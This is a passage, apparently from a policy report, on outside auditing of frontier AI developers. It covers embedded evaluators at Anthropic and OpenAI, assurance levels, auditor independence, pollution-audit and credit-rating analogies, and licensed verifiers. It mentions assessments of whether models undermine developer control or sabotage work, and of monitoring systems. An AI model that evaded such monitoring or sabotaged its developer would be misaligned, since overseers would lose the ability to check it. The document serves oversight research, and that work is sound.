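A full audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, covers the whole company, so auditors may need staff interviews, governance records and data on how the company allocates its computing power. With that access, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's Superalignment team received the 20 percent of computing power the company had promised it, which could not have been determined by testing a model.

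In the release-day case, a member of the public might discover the classifier's weakness the weekend after launch. An evaluator with internal access could read Monday's result and examine the 40 successful attacks. An auditor could also find out whether the company's framework forbids the release, who wanted to go ahead anyway and whether any director knew.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even an auditor with good access may have to take much of the company's information on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

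| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the findings cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
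| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, though serious deception remains possible | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would allow the company to deceive the auditor on an important point | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier stops 99 percent of expert attacks. At AAL-1, an auditor might attack the classifier and count how many attacks succeed, but would have to trust that the developer had supplied the version it planned to release. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the records of earlier tests and ask staff whether management had left any out. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the developer had prepared a special version for the audit, altered its logs or hidden a more dangerous model elsewhere.

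Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for both technical and organizational reasons, and recommend research and early pilots to change this. Part of the difficulty is that the developer owns the machines, runs the software that keeps the logs and employs the people the auditor interviews. Interviews can expose lies but can't rule them out. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the model it tested is the one running in the company's data centers, preferably without taking a copy of the secret weights. It would also have to keep checking, since a finding can become misleading within days or weeks when the company changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

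METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a careful outside evaluator could do. For its pilot review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR (2026) read the complete version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR could assess the evidence Anthropic gave it, but could not easily find evidence that Anthropic had overlooked or left out.

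An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, so they can look things up without waiting for the company to answer. This brings practice closer to AAL-2, but only as far as the contract allows.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other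 companies, but that it generally tries to share such details when the need is great enough, after internal approval.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it and METR have defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

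METR is in the highest of three tiers of outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterward.

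These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a government with legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which is there by agreement.

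### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI announced a different arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with its own assignment.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

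Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what the lab's staff can use: a handful of models (at least one of them unreleased), the models' unedited reasoning, selected evaluations, and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

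OpenAI intends to have METR look for misaligned behavior in its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. METR would set its own priorities within the first assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

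Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The arrangement sounds more like technical consulting than independent assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also compares it to contract work.

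The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specified models and periods | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
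| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything outside the agreed access, unless OpenAI approves a request |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Employees OpenAI has authorized; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
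| Comment on redactions | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect its conclusions | May say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also checks individual Transluce employees for security problems and conflicts of interest before they start. It has good reason to do so, because they will see its unreleased models. But a company with this power could also reject a critic and cite security, so it matters whether the evaluator can report the rejection.

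METR receives no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce and its staff are not taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for evaluation work. This payment creates a conflict of interest that an unpaid evaluator avoids.

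Other developers have been less specific. Tom's Hardware reports that METR also works with Google and Meta, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Anthropic's proposal for embedded evaluators in September. Neither step commits a company to particular terms of access or publication.

### Whether OpenAI kept a veto

Critics of OpenAI's scheme say the company still controls the assessments. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, writes that in a truly independent investigation the company would not have the final say on much of what is covered. The criticism is fair as to scope, since OpenAI decides which models, documents and employees the assessors can use. A veto over the assessors' findings would be a more serious restriction.

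OpenAI has no general veto over what Apollo or Transluce concludes. Transluce has editorial control of its report. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information or demand redactions just because a finding is unfavorable.

But OpenAI can stop the public from seeing some of the evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can limit what Apollo publishes in support of its conclusions. A reader could then learn that Apollo considers a safeguard inadequate but be unable to judge whether Apollo is right. Transluce's terms allow requests to redact any "non-public information", which could cover much of what an embedded evaluator learns. Both evaluators can disclose that redactions affected their work, so overusing them would do some damage to OpenAI's reputation.

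The rule on staff interviews also restricts what Apollo can publish. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. Checking casual remarks is reasonable because employees can be mistaken. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no record of the event exists. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

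Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which gives OpenAI something close to a veto over those results. If OpenAI found a model too dangerous to sell, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce could not tell the public what its tests had found. The complete findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release.

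Anthropic's scheme contains an even clearer veto, because SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's approval. METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous in either scheme and SecureBio's are among the most restrictive, so a fair comparison has to specify the evaluator as well as the developer.

### Altman's September pledge

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November arrangements do not provide this. The strongest evidence comes from Transluce, which had good reason to describe its new partnership favorably but wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

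In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That is a serious limitation, because someone worried about a safeguard may not be on the list, and the dismissals in October have made some staff nervous about talking to outsiders.

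OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Anthropic agrees that there are no standards, but it gave METR much broader access a month earlier, so a frontier developer can offer such access to at least one evaluator before the industry agrees on rules.

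Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked its announcement to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He suspects the company is retreating to a weaker commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger one. Transluce reports that it and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. OpenAI could still fulfill the pledge, but the first phase falls short of it.

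### What evaluators have published so far

An evaluator with strong contractual rights may still be reluctant to use them, so contracts are only part of the evidence. METR has published reviews that draw on confidential evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR considered five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where such evidence informed its conclusions, which helps readers see what they can't check for themselves.

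For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information on how they monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model. Such a schedule makes it harder for a developer to avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model in-house.

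A pilot at OpenAI in July and August had tighter restrictions. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently. Apollo and Transluce have since secured the right from OpenAI to explain how redactions affect their work.

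The new arrangements at OpenAI are at an early stage. Transluce starts in early December, and Apollo will produce two reports from its four-month assessment. Both organizations will describe the conditions they worked under. Transluce will do this using AEF-1, a published standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. If more evaluators use it, readers will be able to compare terms without piecing them together from announcements.

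### Evaluators' capacity

Evaluators also need enough staff to use the access they get. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC (2026).

The $71 million is very little next to the developers' spending. It would cover roughly nine hours of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for one year, which average about $190 million a day. The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect, because an evaluator doesn't have to train frontier models and may use the developer's computers. But evaluators and developers compete for the same researchers, and developers can offer them much more money.

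CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its staff. Teams of that size at six developers would take up over 70 percent of the staff, leaving few people to design new tests or investigate incidents. Clubic reports that METR's other researchers have no access to the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents most of METR's experts from checking their colleagues' conclusions.

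AI can do some of an evaluator's work, but not always well. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. They warned that the agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers, Mother Jones reports. An evaluator that uses AI models to inspect other AI models also risks having both miss the same problem.

More evaluators are entering the field. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in funding in August. But experience with business tasks doesn't qualify an evaluator to judge a classifier meant to block help with biological weapons, and a young firm that needs customers may hesitate to offend a large developer.

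Security also limits what outside evaluators may see. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably ask a small non-profit to improve its defenses before trusting it with secrets, or have the non-profit's staff work only on the developer's machines, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot.

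### An evaluator on release day

In the release-day case, the chief executive shouldn't cite the outside evaluator's results to support Friday's launch, because they apply only to an earlier version of the model. The evaluator may not know that the new version has failed a test.

An embedded team with METR's access at Anthropic could learn about the failure on Monday. It could ask the engineers about the 40 successful attacks and urge the chief executive to wait. If the chief executive refused, it could tell the public that the company was about to release a model with a failing safeguard.

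The team might not be able to publish its statement by Friday, because the developer would first check it for information the developer was entitled to redact. If the check took a week, the model would already be on sale. METR had asked developers to agree to timely publication, and a contract could require a decision on an urgent redaction within 24 hours.

An assessor with a narrower assignment would be in a weaker position. OpenAI's four assessments concentrate on alignment and monitoring, so they would probably not cover a failed biology classifier. SecureBio has the relevant expertise, but it would need Anthropic's permission to publish.

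A full account of the weakness could also help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a product already on sale, but before a launch, the company can delay the release until it fixes the flaw. If it launches before fixing the flaw and keeps the evaluator quiet, users and the public are exposed to a danger that only the company and the evaluator know about. The evaluator could reduce this risk by announcing, without describing the attack, that a required safeguard had failed.

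The prospect of publication may influence the chief executive even if the evaluator can't stop the launch. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance of getting caught from 25 to 75 percent, the penalty needed to deter the company would fall from $600 million to $200 million. But customers, investors, a court or a regulator would still have to impose that penalty. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

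An evaluator's best chance of preventing a release is therefore to reach someone who can stop it. Transluce can take disputes over its terms to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. In the release-day case, a developer would need to let evaluators take urgent safety findings directly to a committee like this one. The committee could then halt the launch on Wednesday. If it let the launch go ahead, its members would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been warned.

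## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

Anthropic and OpenAI picked the evaluators who now work inside them. METR and Transluce take no fee for this, but Anthropic pays Faculty, and a larger auditing industry would need a steady income. In other industries that income nearly always comes from the client, an arrangement usually called auditee-pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, companies hired their auditors directly.

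### What independence means

An auditor's independence depends on four things:

- who selects the auditor;
- who pays it;
- who can dismiss it;
- what other business it wants from the client.

An auditor's independence depends on more than who pays it. A listed US company pays its financial auditor, but a committee of its directors must do the hiring and firing. A non-profit that takes no money from an AI developer may still depend on it for access to the next model, and the developer can in practice dismiss the non-profit by withdrawing that access. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence puts implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could lead them to lose access.

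Auditors can have other financial ties to the company they audit, including consulting contracts, future audits, jobs for their staff and shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some assessors will come from AI companies and often can't sell their stock for some time. An auditor who still owns shares in a developer could lose money if her report delays a launch.

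### Why auditee-pays may corrupt audits

An auditor wants its clients to hire it again, and a client usually prefers a favorable report because regulators, customers or investors will act on it. The client can see at once whether the report is favorable, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it is true, which is why they need an auditor. On this argument, an auditor that softens its findings keeps clients that a stricter one would lose, so lenient auditors gradually take over the market.

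This can happen without a bribe. Some psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. In the release-day case, 40 of 1,000 attacks got past the classifier, and the limit was 10. An auditor hoping for next year's contract might decide that 31 of the 40 answers were too vague to help anyone. Each of those judgments might look defensible, but together they would reduce the count to nine, just under the limit.

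Defenders of letting companies pay their own auditors reply that auditors have a reputation to protect. If the public learns that an auditor issued a false report, its approval becomes worthless to every client. Suppose an auditor has ten clients who pay $2 million each. A lenient report saves one contract, but exposure would cost the auditor all ten, so leniency is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. With two clients, the threshold rises to 50 percent. An AI auditor may be closer to the second case, because there are only a few frontier developers.

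### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Two industries with well-known firms provide a test of the reply about reputation. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid for the grades. Before the 2008 crash, banks that bundled mortgages into securities could take their business to whichever agency rated the securities most generously. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received this grade that year.

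Payment was not the only cause, since the agencies also relied on poor models and house prices fell across the whole country. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron had hidden large debts in its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen employees had destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm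 remained.

Enron's $52 million was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. By the arithmetic above, the firm should have given up Enron rather than risk its reputation even slightly. But individual partners sign audits, and the partner in charge of the Enron account relied on that one client far more than the firm did. A firm's reputation does little to restrain a partner whose career depends on keeping a particular client happy.

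Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. But companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress declined to do so. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that made issuers pay upfront for credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues could find no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

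### The Gujarat experiment

They therefore tried one in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and send the results to the state regulator. On paper, the system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

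Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

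- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

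Near the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors had reported under each system.

The old system was largely corrupt. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with about 73 percent falling between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, the share of compliant readings was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the re-measurements.

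The new system cut this false compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't only due to better firms joining. Auditors still weren't perfectly honest, since their particle readings fell just below the limit more than twice as often as the engineers' did.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

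The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when readings were less than 50 percent above the limit.

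The same project tested another remedy, doubling government inspections from about two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports that, in preliminary results, inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

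The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped just when the bonus began. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant if no one re-measured the pollution, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

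Reputation did have some value in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion study by the same economists, found that some auditors did good work even under the old system. These auditors, apparently a minority whom the regulator trusted, seemed to earn more for both audits and consulting, though the estimates are imprecise. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties.

### From smokestacks to classifiers

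Random assignment and central payment could work for AI too, because neither depends on what the auditor measures. The difficulty is that AI has few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year doing much the same work at similar plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many specialize. A lottery might assign experts on deceptive models to test a biology classifier. Auditors would also need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and changing them every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

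Re-measurement is harder to transfer to AI safeguards. The limit for particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two teams with the same equipment at the same chimney should get similar results. Classifiers have no such agreed measurement. In the release-day case, a second team that drew another 1,000 attacks at random from the same pool would usually see between 28 and 52 successes, so an auditor's report of nine would be suspect. But expert attackers invent their own methods, so a brilliant team might succeed 90 times and a mediocre one five times, even if both reported their results honestly.

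A second team could still repeat the auditor's exact attacks on the same version of the model. This would show whether the auditor had reported its results honestly, but not whether it had tried hard enough. An auditor that wanted to please its client could choose easy attacks.

Other claims by AI developers are more like pollution readings, for example that monitoring covered every training run or that the model on sale is the version the company tested. A second auditor with enough access could check these facts and expect to agree with the first. Re-checking should therefore work best for audits of records and procedures, and worst for judgments about how dangerous a model is.

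AI audits may also lack the threat that made Gujarat's factories respond. The state's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, while under SB 53 California can seek a penalty but can't block a launch. An honest audit might change a developer's behavior through its customers, insurers or directors. But the plants slightly above the limit, which faced only mild penalties, give little reason to expect accurate information alone to be enough.

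### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that paying auditors for every violation they find would not solve the problem. The model extends the race model of Han and colleagues by adding auditors, whom companies must use.

Each auditor in the model chooses to be careful or careless. Careful auditors have to buy better tools and hire better staff, so they lose 1 unit of profit unless the government pays them something. Careless auditors break even and catch nothing. The government can't tell them apart, but companies know which kind they have before deciding how safely to behave. Many companies learn to behave safely only when the auditor is careful.

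The table shows what auditors earn from such companies when the government's payment is 1.2 units.

| Payment scheme | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The same payment to everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| A payment the auditor forfeits if it misses a violation | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, which the paper calls an adversarial incentive, a careful auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it finds no violations, earns no bounty and can't recover its costs. A careless auditor at least breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing in careful audits, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a careful auditor still has no violations to collect it on.

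Under the third scheme, a "vigilant" incentive, every auditor gets paid, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behavior that the auditor should have caught. Careful auditors then end up with more money than careless ones, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of careful auditing. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect, while vigilant incentives led many auditors to be careful. Some auditors became complacent once companies were behaving well, which let unsafe practices return. The scheme also slowed companies down unnecessarily in some low-risk situations.

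Vigilant incentives work only if the government finds out what auditors missed. For common harms, such as leaks of customer data, it could wait for incidents, but it should not wait for an attack to learn that an auditor overlooked a route to a biological weapon. Random re-checks like those in Gujarat could reveal careless audits before anyone is hurt, at least for claims that a second auditor can verify. The Gujarat bonus also rewarded auditors for accuracy rather than for finding violations, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

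### Remedies for AI audits

The main proposals change different parts of an auditor's independence.

| Remedy | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing payment | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors | Developer, by ending access | No fees, but still needs future access |
| Cooling-off periods | Developer | Developer | Developer | Limits job offers |
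| Central fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund | No change |
| Assignment by a third party | The third party | Developer or a fund | The third party | No change |
| Auditor of auditors | Developer | Developer | Developer, though the overseer can also bar an auditor | The overseer can restrict it |

Refusing payment is the only remedy an evaluator can adopt alone. METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach, and describes this as its standard policy (METR, 2026). It also turns down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This rules out some of the richest potential donors in the field, including Anthropic's founders, who have pledged most of their shares to charity.

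METR still depends on developers in other ways. AI companies have given it access and tokens, which are credits for running their models. In the investigation at OpenAI, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on site for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents had behaved and excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. So an unpaid investigator could report freely on a question OpenAI had helped choose, but not on whether OpenAI had adequately protected the public.

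Evaluators who accept money can at least disclose it promptly. The research non-profit Epoch AI revealed in December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that the delay led to allegations of impropriety. The delay doesn't prove that the money affected the test.

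Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period before people move from a developer to an auditor or the other way. An auditor who can't join the developer next year has less reason to impress it. But with so few qualified people, a long ban could leave auditors short of staff who understand how developers work. A narrower rule would exclude fewer of them by stopping people only from auditing their recent employer or joining a company they had just audited.

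A central fund would cut the direct link between an auditor's report and its fee. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at $10 million to $50 million a year per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. As a rough check, 0.05 percent of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic has to pay for purchases and leases within a year is about $35 million. That is half of what METR recently raised in six months, so contributions of this size could pay for a lot more auditing.

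Developers would contribute voluntarily, so a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this. In an appendix on the auditee-pays model, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including levies, payment by insurers or business customers, and a pool run by a regulator. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both want an accurate picture of the risk. But they recommend no single model, since there is little evidence about how any of them works.

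Having a third party assign auditors stops companies from choosing their own, and the companies being audited tend to resist it. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities like those that had failed in the financial crisis. The final law required a study first, and the SEC never set up the system. For AI, the third party could assign auditors to developers by expertise rather than at random, and let a developer object only on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest or poor security.

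Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. This non-profit would set standards subject to final government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Developers could still choose their own auditors, but an outside body could sanction those auditors. Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to revoke a certificate does little unless someone regularly checks the work. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore need its own technical staff and its own access to developers' models and records to check more than the auditors' paperwork.

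## Licensed verifiers and insurers

An overseer's power to bar careless auditors does not extend to developers that ignore sound audits. A legislature could fix this and still leave the technical work to private parties by requiring developers to get approval from a licensed verifier or to carry insurance against the harm their models cause. A verifier would risk losing its license if it approved an unsafe model, and an insurer would risk its own money if it covered one.

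### How a regulatory market works

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, calls the licensing approach a regulatory market. She worked it out for AI with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. It has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum chance that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.
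2. Private organizations apply for a license by showing how they would get developers to meet that outcome.
3. Every developer has to hire a licensed organization and follow its technical rules, but may choose which one.
4. The government tracks the results and can revoke the license of an organization whose clients fall short.

Recent bills call these organizations independent verification organizations (IVOs). In the release-day case, the company decided that no more than 1 in 100 expert attacks should succeed. In a regulatory market, the government would instead set the tolerable risk of a biological attack. An IVO would then work out what share of attacks on the classifier could succeed without exceeding that risk, who should carry out the test attacks, and how often to repeat the test.

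LawAI's August 2026 essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also describes a version that the policy analyst Dean Ball calls "private governance" and that the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Hadfield would require developers to buy the oversight, but in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in. Those that pass earn a trusted label and "legal clarity", which in practice means a stronger position in lawsuits.

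A voluntary scheme mostly attracts developers that expect to pass, while careless ones can stay away. Better protection in court might persuade careless developers to join, but stronger protection also reduces what victims can recover when the verifier makes a mistake.

### Speed and expertise against leniency

Supporters of regulatory markets argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that government rules will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers work more closely with the technology, and that competition should push these verifiers to find better tests.

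The argument that rules become outdated is strong. Within a few years, Anthropic found that it could no longer clearly tell whether models it had built crossed its own capability thresholds. An independent verification organization (IVO) could replace an outdated test in days, but the government has to act first, and that takes time. California signed its IVO law in September 2026 and plans to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027. At the pace Gomez and colleagues estimate, each developer will make about two major releases in that time.

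The claim about competition is weaker because verifiers might compete on leniency, as credit rating agencies and Gujarat's auditors did. LawAI considers this the main design flaw of the current IVO proposals, since developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

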